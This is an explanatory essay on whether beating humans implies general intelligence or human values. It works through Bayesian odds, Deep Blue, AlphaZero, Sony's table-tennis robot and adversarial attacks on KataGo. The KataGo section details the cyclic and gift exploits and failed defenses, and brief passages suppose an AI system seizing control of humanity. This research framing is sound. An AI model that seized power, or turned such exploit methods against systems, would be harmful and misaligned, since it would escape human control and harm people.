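# Does the ability to defeat humans imply human-level intelligence or human moral values?

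## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Machines defeat people at a growing number of tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) listed Go, chess, poker and drone racing among the tasks at which artificial intelligence (AI) is superhuman, which means better than the best human at that task but not necessarily at any other. Many people infer from such victories that whatever can beat a human must have a humanlike mind, in that it is as intelligent as a human, has similar wants, or has a similar sense of right and wrong. This inference matters most for a system that might one day defeat humanity as a whole, but it is easier to examine in a smaller contest.

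On September 18, 2026, the San Francisco company Robot Entertainment Kombat had Frankie LaPenna, who makes stunt videos for social media, fight three humanoid robots in a cage, one after another. The second resembled the machine in the *Terminator* films. The organizers listed it at six feet and 200 pounds, with a kick force of 850 pounds. One of its kicks sent LaPenna flying across the cage. TMZ's *Influencer Frankie LaPenna Gets Butt Kicked By Terminator-like Robot In Boxing Match* (2026) presented the bout as a test of whether robots will eventually take over humanity, and added that "it's not looking good for us".

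The match was a poor test. A man offstage controlled the robot through a headset, as Prada (2026) reported in *A TikTok Influencer Fought a Robot in the Octagon*, and the event advertised a virtual-reality game in which people pilot fighting androids. Prada also pointed out that an amateur stuntman knows how to make a fall look good. The robots also didn't clearly win. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted in Slashdot's *'Human Vs. Robot' Cage Match Was Illegal, Says California* (2026), LaPenna easily beat a small "child robot", came back to beat the Terminator after its head fell off, and gave up only against the third machine, when he was too tired to go on. Barmann (2026) watched the videos and doubted that score in *That Humanoid Fighting Robot Startup on Van Ness*.

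Even if the robots had won all three bouts, steel and motors would be enough to explain the result. Ken Goldberg, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *New York Times* that a "heavily motorized system" will dominate a human and that nobody should find this surprising. The fight did show that humanoid robots have become sturdier and better balanced. TechSpot's *Humanoid robots pummel YouTuber in cage matches* (2026) observed that not long ago a slight push would have knocked one over. The general intelligence, human desires and presumably conscience involved in the fight belonged to the operator, and everyone already knew that humans have these.

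A tiger acts without a human operator and can kill an unarmed human with its weight, teeth and claws, but nobody concludes that tigers could learn algebra. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* applies the point to other species, arguing that the smarter animal doesn't always prevail. Humans are smarter than chimpanzees and control their future, but that is only one case. Lions and leopards live alongside chimpanzees and kill them fairly often.

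### Three claims in one

"Victory implies a human-like mind" combines three claims, one about intelligence, one about desires and one about moral values. Each could be true while the others are false.

A workable definition of intelligence, from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), is the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. A narrow domain is a bounded kind of task with its own rules or measure of success, such as chess, table tennis or hand-to-hand fighting. A system confined to one domain may excel at it and still be unable to do anything else. The paper gives the example that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

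General intelligence, in the sense that matters here, requires both competence across a wide range of tasks and the ability to learn unfamiliar ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt the AI researcher François Chollet's distinction between skill and learning ability. *Skill* is how well a system performs a task now, however it came to perform that well. *Learning ability* is how quickly it acquires new skills, for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Someone who has memorized a Portuguese phrasebook and someone who picks up languages easily may order dinner equally well in Lisbon, but the second person would learn to do it in Hungarian sooner. Aguirre distinguishes narrow from general-purpose AI in much the same way. A narrow system needs retraining for each new task, whereas a general-purpose one can do many things its makers never explicitly trained it to do and can learn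 new tasks as it operates.

"Human-level" is harder to define. Aguirre raises two problems with the term. People differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work, so there is no one human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so a machine could be far above people on some and far below them on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the second problem. If we listed every type of mental task, weighted each one, and combined a system's performance on all of them into one number, we might get an intelligence of 3.56. But there would always be another, about equally plausible way of doing this that gave a very different figure, and no principled way to choose between them.

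Winning a contest shows where the winner stands on only one of the many dimensions of intelligence. The claim about intelligence owes much of its appeal to the assumption that there is a single scale. If there were, and a hard contest measured a mind's place on it, a machine that beat the best humans would rank above them and could presumably do whatever they can. "Human-level" is a vague term, but it can mean able to do roughly what a person can, both in range of tasks and in learning new ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. This definition leaves borderline cases unclear, but it clearly excludes tigers and chess programs.

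The claim about desires concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only as a means to something else, as when someone wants a train ticket in order to get somewhere. Human final goals plausibly include comfort, company, safety and the good opinion of others. According to Aguirre, an AI system's goals may match its training objective, as winning does for a program that plays Go; a user may supply them along with the task; or the system may form its own goals that are only indirectly connected with its training. None of these sources reliably produces human desires. Tigers share some desires with people, such as the desire for food, because both are mammals with bodies to feed, and they would share those desires even if they lost every fight.

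Moral values need to be divided further into *moral knowledge*, which is knowing what people judge right or wrong, and *moral motivation*, which is being moved to act on that knowledge. A good swindler must know what honest people expect of one another, but has very little moral motivation. Aguirre makes a related distinction between reliable good behavior and genuine care, using the example of an employee who follows every order perfectly but has no commitment to the organization's purpose. Genuine care in this sense need not involve emotion or consciousness. Aguirre wants strong enough reason to rely on a system's values when lives are at stake, which is difficult to get by looking at the system from outside.

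(Moral standing is a different matter again. A being has it if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Tormenting a tiger wrongs the tiger, on most people's view, although the tiger has no moral values at all.)

Keeping the three claims separate prevents the common mistake of arguing that a winner must be clever and then assuming that it must also be wise or kind. That conclusion needs its own argument. Philosophers who accept the orthogonality thesis think no such argument will succeed, because they believe more or less any level of intelligence could accompany more or less any final goal.

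### Entailment and evidence

The word "implies" also has two meanings, and separating them resolves much of the disagreement. In the strict sense, victory *entails* general intelligence if nothing could possibly win without it. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and counterexamples are easy to find. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote several from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, calculators beat people at arithmetic, and chess programs beat them at chess.

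The entailment is hard to save by restricting it to contests that demand real intelligence, because it isn't clear which contests those are. People once regarded mastery of chess as a summit of human intellect, but demoted it after machines mastered the game. If we exclude a contest whenever a machine wins it, the claim becomes empty, because no machine's win could count against it.

So the strict claim is false for contests in general. The weaker claim is that victory is *evidence* of general intelligence, meaning that it makes general intelligence more probable without guaranteeing it. A positive medical test is evidence of disease in the same sense, even though some healthy people also test positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains that interpreting such a result requires knowing how often sick people test positive, how often healthy people test negative,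 and how common the disease is.

Victory over humans can stand in for the test. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and $W$ the observation that it wins. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change belief, then takes this form:

$$\frac{P(G \mid W)}{P(\neg G \mid W)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)} \times \frac{P(W \mid G)}{P(W \mid \neg G)}$$

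The left side is the posterior odds that the system has general intelligence, given that it won. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before anyone saw the contest. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of winning with general intelligence divided by the probability of winning without it. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, as in Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem*.

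As an invented example, the prior probability that a system has general intelligence might be 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If systems without general intelligence win exactly as often as systems with it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a victory provides no evidence, so the odds stay the same. If systems with general intelligence are 50 times as likely to win, the posterior odds are 50 to 99, and the probability rises to 50/149, or about 34%. This is a large increase, but general intelligence is still less likely than not. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 99. The prior odds matter as much as the ratio. Someone who started at even odds would end at about 98% with a ratio of 50.

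Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 systems have general intelligence, and that all 100 can win but only 2% of the other 9,900 can, which makes the ratio 50. Then 100 winners have general intelligence and 198 don't, so the probability that a winner has it is 100 out of 298, the same 34%. This probability depends only on the mix of winners, so including more systems that never win doesn't change it. For example, adding a million thermostats makes general intelligence rarer, which lowers the prior odds, but also makes victory rarer among systems without it, which raises the ratio by exactly enough to cancel the first change.

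### Why the contest matters

The likelihood ratio cannot exceed $1/P(W \mid \neg G)$, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a tenth of the systems without general intelligence can win, the ratio is at most 10, and prior odds of 1 to 99 rise to no more than 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A victory is therefore strong evidence of general intelligence only when there are few ways to win without it. This is an instance of the principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The competing hypothesis here is always that the winner used other means, such as steel and motors in the cage, teeth in the jungle, or fast specialized calculation at the chessboard.

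For chess, the ratio may even be below 1. Nearly all people have general intelligence but would lose to the world champion. If one in a thousand generally intelligent systems could beat the champion, and one in a hundred other systems could because they were built to play chess, the ratio would be a tenth, and a win would count slightly against general intelligence. These figures are also invented, but a win at a game for which people build specialized machines should be treated as weak evidence of general intelligence.

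Taking control of the world looks different because it seems to require many abilities at once. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues against AI doom, one participant held that a system would have to be close to the best at all of them to conquer the world, and thought this very unlikely. Another agreed about the requirement but thought a system was more likely to meet it, expecting such abilities to improve together in general-purpose AI. If they are right about the requirement, few systems could win with narrow abilities and the ratio would be high, but a single workable narrow route to control would lower it.

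The ratio also depends on what is competing. In people, a high score on an intelligence test may go along with broader abilities. Language models can score above the human average, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this does not establish human-level general intelligence, because a correlation found in one species need not hold in a different kind of system. They also argue that a bizarre mistake no person would make does not prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it.

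Better evidence would come from one system winning at many unrelated tasks. If five wins each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 243, which would raise odds of 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%. This multiplication is valid only if the wins are independent once we know whether the system has general intelligence, and wins at five board games that yield to the same method are far from independent. Wins at tasks for which nobody had prepared the system would be stronger evidence, because they rule out task-specific preparation, the most likely narrow explanation, and test learning ability directly.

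The same arithmetic works for desires and values, but with different ratios. A conscience neither helps nor hinders a chess player, so the ratio for moral motivation is about 1. In a struggle for control of humanity it could well be lower, because a system that shared the ordinary conviction that subjugating people is wrong would have a reason to hold back. A seizure of power would therefore count against its having that conviction, though not decisively, since plenty of people with ordinary consciences have joined in conquests. The same victory could also be evidence that the system understood human morality, because anyone who needs allies or needs to avoid suspicion does better by knowing what people resent and what they will forgive.

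## Were the machines that beat human champions generally intelligent?

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, suggested that building a successful chess machine would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Good chess seemed to require planning, judgment and a sense of what matters, and a machine with those abilities could presumably do many other things. Simon had predicted a year earlier that a program would be world chess champion within ten years.

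The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter turned this idea into a testable prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. A program that could do so would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. If someone proposed a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

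Hofstadter based this expectation on the work of Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion who had studied how chess programs differed from human experts. The best programs of the mid-1970s played like good amateurs. A strong human player sees at a glance what kind of position is on the board and what kind of strategy it calls for, whereas the programs looked ahead through huge numbers of possible continuations. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognize abstract concepts.

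This was a reasonable account of how people play chess, but it assumed a machine would have to play in a similar way. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that the prediction had been "dead wrong".

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue listed its legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function gave each final position a score, which was higher the better the position looked for Deep Blue. The machine then worked backward, on the assumption that each side would choose what was best for itself. If $E(s)$ is the evaluation of a position $s$, and $s_a$ is the position that results from making move $a$, the value of a position is

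$$V(s) = \begin{cases} E(s) & \text{at the depth limit} \\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is the machine's turn} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

Alpha-beta search avoids much of this work. Suppose one move guarantees the machine a score of at least 1, and the opponent has a reply to a second move that reduces the score to −2. The machine can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because −2 is worse than the score the first move guarantees.

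Much of the rest of Deep Blue's strength came from speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reported that each of its chess chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The machine had 480 of these chips and averaged about 200 million positions a second, well short of their combined maximum. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

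Deep Blue's engineers designed its evaluation function. They aimed to put every consideration they could find in chess books onto the chip, and they added terms to correct the known weaknesses of computer players. The machine therefore contained a lot of human chess knowledge, but only as amounts to add to or subtract from a score.

After Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996, Davis remarked on how little knowledge of chess the machine had. It could only produce a very good next move. It couldn't define checkmate or determine whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one, which a child can work out after learning that bishops move diagonally.

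Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right that people can step outside a game and think about it from a higher level. In his account, Kasparov won in 1996 by working out where the machine was weak and steering the games there. Davis expected that some later program might win anyway, but he thought a reasoner with this power of abstraction would still be far more creative and adaptable than one without it. Hofstadter later concluded that chess, like calculating the digits of π before it, had turned out to be more mechanical than people had realized.

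### Programs that learn by playing themselves

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible states, and nobody managed to write a function that evaluated Go positions as reliably as Deep Blue's evaluated chess positions. The London company DeepMind solved this by having a neural network learn the evaluation. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. AlphaGo began by learning from the games of human experts. Its successor AlphaZero was given only the rules, started from random play, and learned entirely by playing against copies of itself (self-play).

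KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses AlphaZero's method with some improvements. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), its network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The *policy* gives each possible next move a probability, which works as a list of suggestions. The *value* estimates the chance of winning from that position.

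A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses both outputs to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates the new position, and the result updates the average for every move along the path. In AlphaZero, each step of a pass takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

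$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result so far of passes that took the move, $P(a)$ is the probability that the policy gave it, $n(a)$ is the number of passes that have taken it, $N$ is the number that have taken any move from this position, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Take an invented example with $c=1$ and two moves. One has a policy probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.55 after 50 passes, so its total is about 0.64. The other has a probability of 0.3 and an average result of 0.50 after only 3 passes, so its total is about 1.05, and the next pass goes there. The formula favors moves that look good but moves on to neglected ones before long. When the search ends, the program plays the move that it examined most.

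Search generally finds better moves than the policy first suggests, so the program uses search to play games against itself and learns from the results. Training adjusts the policy to imitate the moves the search chose, and adjusts the value to predict who won. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. This cycle repeats over far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

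DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and it beat the strongest existing program in each. Of the champion machines, it is the most plausible example of some general intelligence, because nobody had to teach it strategy for any of the three games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network, like Deep Blue, could not play Go, because its inputs describe a chessboard and its outputs are chess moves.

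If we count the training algorithm as the system, rather than the network that plays, then the system could learn several games. But it could only learn games that a computer can simulate quickly and exactly, with fixed rules, a clear winner and nothing hidden from either player. People also had to choose each game, program its rules and start the training.

### Hidden information

In most real conflicts, each side has to guess what the other has and is planning. Winning under those conditions looks more like evidence of a humanlike mind, because it seems to involve bluffing and thinking about what other people believe.

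Fog of War chess is a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the enemy king. The computer scientists Zhang and Sandholm present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for the variant, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026). Obscuro won 97 games and lost 3 against players of varying skill. It then beat the top-ranked player on chess.com by 16 games to 4, although the games took place over two days and the human had a night to study the first ten.

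Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has observed so far, usually up to a million. On each turn it samples at most a few hundred and builds a small game tree from them. It computes an approximate Nash equilibrium for that tree, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. It then uses the equilibrium to decide which parts of the tree to extend, and repeats these two steps until its time is up. The resulting strategy may choose randomly between moves, because predictable moves reveal information. Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves, and only when the calculation indicates that doing so is safe.

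This is difficult because each player has to consider what the other might believe, which depends on what the other thinks the first player believes. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions that look completely unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think". Earlier methods, which had produced superhuman poker programs, had to consider every possibility connected in this way. There are at most about 1.6 million of these in two-player Texas hold'em, but there can be $10^{18}$ in Fog of War chess. Obscuro limits this reasoning by discarding a position once the player knows that the opponent knows that the player knows it is not the actual position. This could occasionally discard something important, but it works well in practice, and the program still reasons about its opponent enough to bluff.

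Obscuro's search method doesn't depend on the game, but its evaluations of positions come from Stockfish 14, a program for ordinary chess. With those evaluations, Obscuro scored 82% against the previous best program for its game. It still won, with 55%, when it used a crude substitute that counted only pieces and visible squares. Zhang and Sandholm expect some more complex games to need other techniques, because Obscuro depends on a ready-made evaluation and on a list of possible positions short enough to fit in memory. Its reasoning about belief consists of tracking which boards are compatible with what each player has seen, which wouldn't help it tell whether a person was lying.

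Generals.io, an online strategy game, adds time pressure. Each player has a base, called a general, somewhere on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and tries to find and capture the other's. Fog hides everything except a player's own territory and the cells next to it. Both players move at once, every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for the game in seven days on four graphics processors. It learned from self-play alone, with no human games to imitate. The only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (Whether a reward makes a system want to win is a separate question.)

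An untrained agent that moves at random almost never finds a distant enemy base, so it would have had little to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart and moved them farther apart in stages as the network improved. The trained agent then spent two months on the public ladder for one-on-one games. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Its record against the two highest-rated humans was 189–67 and 32–18.

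These are clear victories at a game of planning, concealment and surprise attack. But the network can only choose a cell and one of nine actions for it, so it can't do anything except play Generals.io. It plays only the one-on-one game. Generals.io also has a mode for teams of two and a free-for-all, with nearly the same rules, but Straka and colleagues left learning those to future work. A person who had mastered the one-on-one game could start playing on a team the same day, though perhaps without winning.

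### Sony's table tennis robot

Ace, a table tennis robot from the Japanese company Sony, plays without a human operator, unlike the cage-fighting robots of September 2026. Nine cameras locate the ball and three sensors measure its spin. A neural network controls an arm with eight joints and can correct a stroke a thousand times a second. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, the network learned in a physics simulation, from situations based on recordings of human play.

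In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) describes these players as athletes with more than ten years' experience who train an average of 20 hours a week. Ace lost to two professionals but took one game from one of them. *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026) reports that in December 2025 it beat both of the new elite players it faced and one of two professionals. Between February and April 2026 it faced eight professionals with current or recent world rankings and beat seven of them at least once. Those it beat included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medalist who was once ranked fifth.

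Ace is very good, but these results don't show that it is superhuman. One of the eight professionals never lost to it, and it won only a third of its matches against another. Three of the seven it did beat played in internal assessments without outside umpires. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, whose stronger serves and greater power could break through its defense. All eight professionals were also meeting the robot for the first time, so they had little chance to learn its weaknesses. Hirano said it was hard to play because opponents couldn't read its emotions or shake its confidence, as they could with a human.

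Sony AI's account of how Ace improved shows that most of its adaptability came from its engineers. They roughly doubled the size of the network that plays rallies, added recorded shots from stronger opponents to its training, and wrote a new reward for moving into position early. They also made the base more than 4 kilograms lighter, replaced two motors, and cut the time needed to detect the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Serves came from a different process, in which a program searched a large range of serving motions in simulation and the engineers tested the promising ones on the real robot. So even within table tennis, Ace relies on separate systems for rallies and serves.

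Ace can handle some situations that are rare and hard to simulate, such as a ball that clips the net and changes direction. Its makers call this generalization, and it is, within table tennis. Nature Asia reports that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura saw Ace make a shot he had never thought possible, and came to believe that humans could make it too. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, called the breakthrough "much bigger than table tennis" because it showed that AI could perceive, reason and act in complex, fast-changing surroundings. The engineering may well be useful elsewhere, but people would have to build another robot, another simulation and another set of rewards for each new use.

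Deep Blue, AlphaGo, Obscuro, the Generals.io agent and Ace all beat very strong human players without general intelligence. A win in chess or many other contests is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, because people can build a machine specialized for that contest. This holds even when hidden information or physical speed makes the contest harder.

### Do the winners understand their own games?

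A system might lack general intelligence and still have a deep understanding of its one domain. Davis tested Deep Blue's understanding by asking what questions it could answer, which is a little unfair to a machine without language. Researchers can also look for understanding by examining what goes on inside a network or by testing it in situations that it rarely or never met in training.

The Generals.io agent has some understanding by the first test. Straka and colleagues examined one attention head, a component of the agent's network that determines how much weight the network gives to each part of the map. In 2,048 games, they looked at turns after the two sides had met but while the enemy general was still hidden. On 79% of these turns, the head gave the most weight to the patch of the map containing the general or to one next to it. A random guess would be that close 12% of the time.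 Nobody had trained the network to estimate the general's location, so it probably learned this because it helps the agent win. Straka and colleagues didn't establish that the agent uses this head to choose its moves.

In the second test, Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead. It could not read or change the numbers inside KataGo's network, and it played by the normal rules of Go.

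The first attack that this training found exploited a technicality. In Go, the game ends when both players pass. The attacker arranged the board so that KataGo passed too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played its policy's suggestions directly, without search. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule that kept KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

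They repeated the training against this corrected version, and the attacker found a more interesting weakness. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. In the *cyclic attack*, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group with some of the attacker's stones inside, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but its network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, so the program plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the ring is captured and the game is lost.

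Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's search in *visits* per move, the number of passes through the search tree. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

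One member of the team, a Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public Go server, playing under ordinary conditions. The expert won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several other top Go programs.

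This resembles what Davis admired in Kasparov, except that a program found the weakness. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it without finding the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. The attacking program used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. People then extracted a general strategy from the game records and applied it to other opponents. The program itself did poorly against other opponents, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. A human using the strategy could beat Leela Zero even when Leela Zero used 100,000 search visits per move.

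### Attempts to repair KataGo

Practice did not fix KataGo's weakness with rings, which suggests that the problem was more than a lack of experience. In December 2022 its developer began starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same attack.

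Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might be at fault, because it processes the board in small neighborhoods and might therefore misjudge large groups. The new program played at about the level of top humans when it had enough time to search, and won two of three games against professionals.

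All three defenses failed against newly trained attackers, as the results reported by Tseng and colleagues show:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
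| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Cyclic, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from an entirely new weakness. In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the attacker sets up the position so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. The attack needed only 6% of the computation used to train the program it beat, though it became less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

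The defenses did make attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and suggested that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But each defense mostly protected against the shapes the program had trained on. The later attacks used rings of different sizes with different arrangements of stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a human. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the programs had failed to represent a feature of the game that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples in which it decided the result.

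Programs with both kinds of network share the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only copies of itself faces only strategies it would use itself. If neither copy can exploit a badly placed ring, forming one never leads to a loss, and training doesn't correct the mistake.

### Humans have blind spots too

One could defend KataGo by pointing out that people also make strange mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions. Subtle changes to an image that mislead neural networks can also influence human perception.

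The contest was also unequal because Wang and colleagues could play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor. Nobody has done this to a human champion. Someone who could copy Kasparov, erase the copy's memory after every game, and play it millions of times would quite possibly find a bizarre sequence of moves that beat it nearly every time. People are hard to exploit partly because they remember. A professional who lost a large ring of stones to an amateur would be careful with rings the next day, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until its developer releases a new one. Tseng and colleagues mention defenses that would update a program during an attack.

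This reply rebuts the idea that any blind spot disproves understanding, but it does less to explain KataGo's particular mistakes. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, including experts, while the cyclic attack fools a superhuman program but not a human amateur. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily be told how to defend against the attack, and the advice works for rings of any size. KataGo needed many examples and still didn't learn the general principle. Its knowledge of when a group is safe seems to be a very large collection of judgments that work in the positions self-play usually produces. A human's idea of a surrounded group is cruder but covers more cases.

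KataGo is still good at Go despite the attacks. It beats professionals who play normally, and a person who uses the cyclic attack has learned more about KataGo than about Go. The attacks also don't show that every superhuman system has a comparable weakness, because Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A Go program that no attack could beat would be no more generally intelligent than KataGo, because it would still only play Go.

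The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats the best humans, but Wang and colleagues found that it loses to human amateurs. It can defeat a stronger player without having that player's abilities because its method exploits one weakness in one kind of opponent. A machine that found an equally reliable weakness in people could defeat them while understanding very little of what they understand.

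## How can a system beat everyone at a task and still learn worse than a person?

KataGo beats professionals at Go, yet a novice learns to defend a threatened ring of stones far more easily than KataGo does. In the 2019 essay "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet explained how a system can be highly skilled at a task without being good at learning.

Chollet argued that builders can raise a system's skill at a task without making it a better learner, either by building in their own knowledge of it or by giving the system an enormous amount of practice. With enough of either, even a very poor learner can reach almost any level of skill. At the extreme, a program can store the right answer to every possible situation. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions, so a program can play it perfectly by looking each one up in a table. If someone added a fourth row to the board, the program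 could no longer find its moves in the table.

Deep Blue's skill came mainly from built-in chess knowledge and fast hardware, and AlphaZero's came from practice. We can't infer much about either system's learning ability from its final strength unless we also know how much knowledge and practice went into it.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In simplified symbols:

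$$I = \operatorname*{average}_{T}\; w_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T}$$

Here $T$ is a task in the range and $w_T$ is the value of reaching a given level of skill at it. $P_T$ is the system's prior knowledge, meaning how much of a solution it had before it started. $E_T$ is the relevant information it met while practicing. $G_T$ is the generalization difficulty, or how much of the solution the system had to work out because the practice didn't contain it. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. (The full formula also averages over different courses of practice.)

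Suppose two systems reach the same level at the same task, with $G = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$ for both. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 4.9, which is possible because repetitive practice can offer the same information many times. Ignoring the weight, the first scores $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and the second $0.5/5 = 0.1$. Their final performance alone would not reveal this difference. If practice covers every situation the system will face, $G$ is zero and its skill adds nothing to its score.

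Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and it is hard to determine how much information a neural network already contains about a subject. But the formula still shows what to look for besides the score.

### Forty-four million games of chess

The practice that went into AlphaZero is easier to count. In their 2018 paper in *Science*, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that it played 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A generous estimate for a grandmaster would be 20 games a day, every day, for 40 years:

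$$20 \times 365 \times 40 = 292{,}000$$

AlphaZero played about 150 times as many. At the grandmaster's pace, it would have needed some 6,000 years.

This comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero, which ended up much stronger than any grandmaster. It would be fairer to count only the games it played before reaching grandmaster strength. If that took a tenth of its training, which is only an illustrative guess, it would have needed 4.4 million games, still 15 times the human total. Grandmasters also study other people's games, and they come to chess already knowing about plans, threats and opponents. That knowledge belongs in $P$ and reduces the human advantage by an unknown amount. Very little of it is specific to chess, though, because the game is too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for it.

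AlphaZero learned much faster than a person in elapsed time. Its training took nine hours, with 5,000 specialized chips generating games in parallel. A system that needs more practice than a person can therefore still beat everyone at a game that a computer can simulate. But the need for more practice is a serious obstacle when practice is slow, expensive or dangerous, as it is in running a company or fighting a war.

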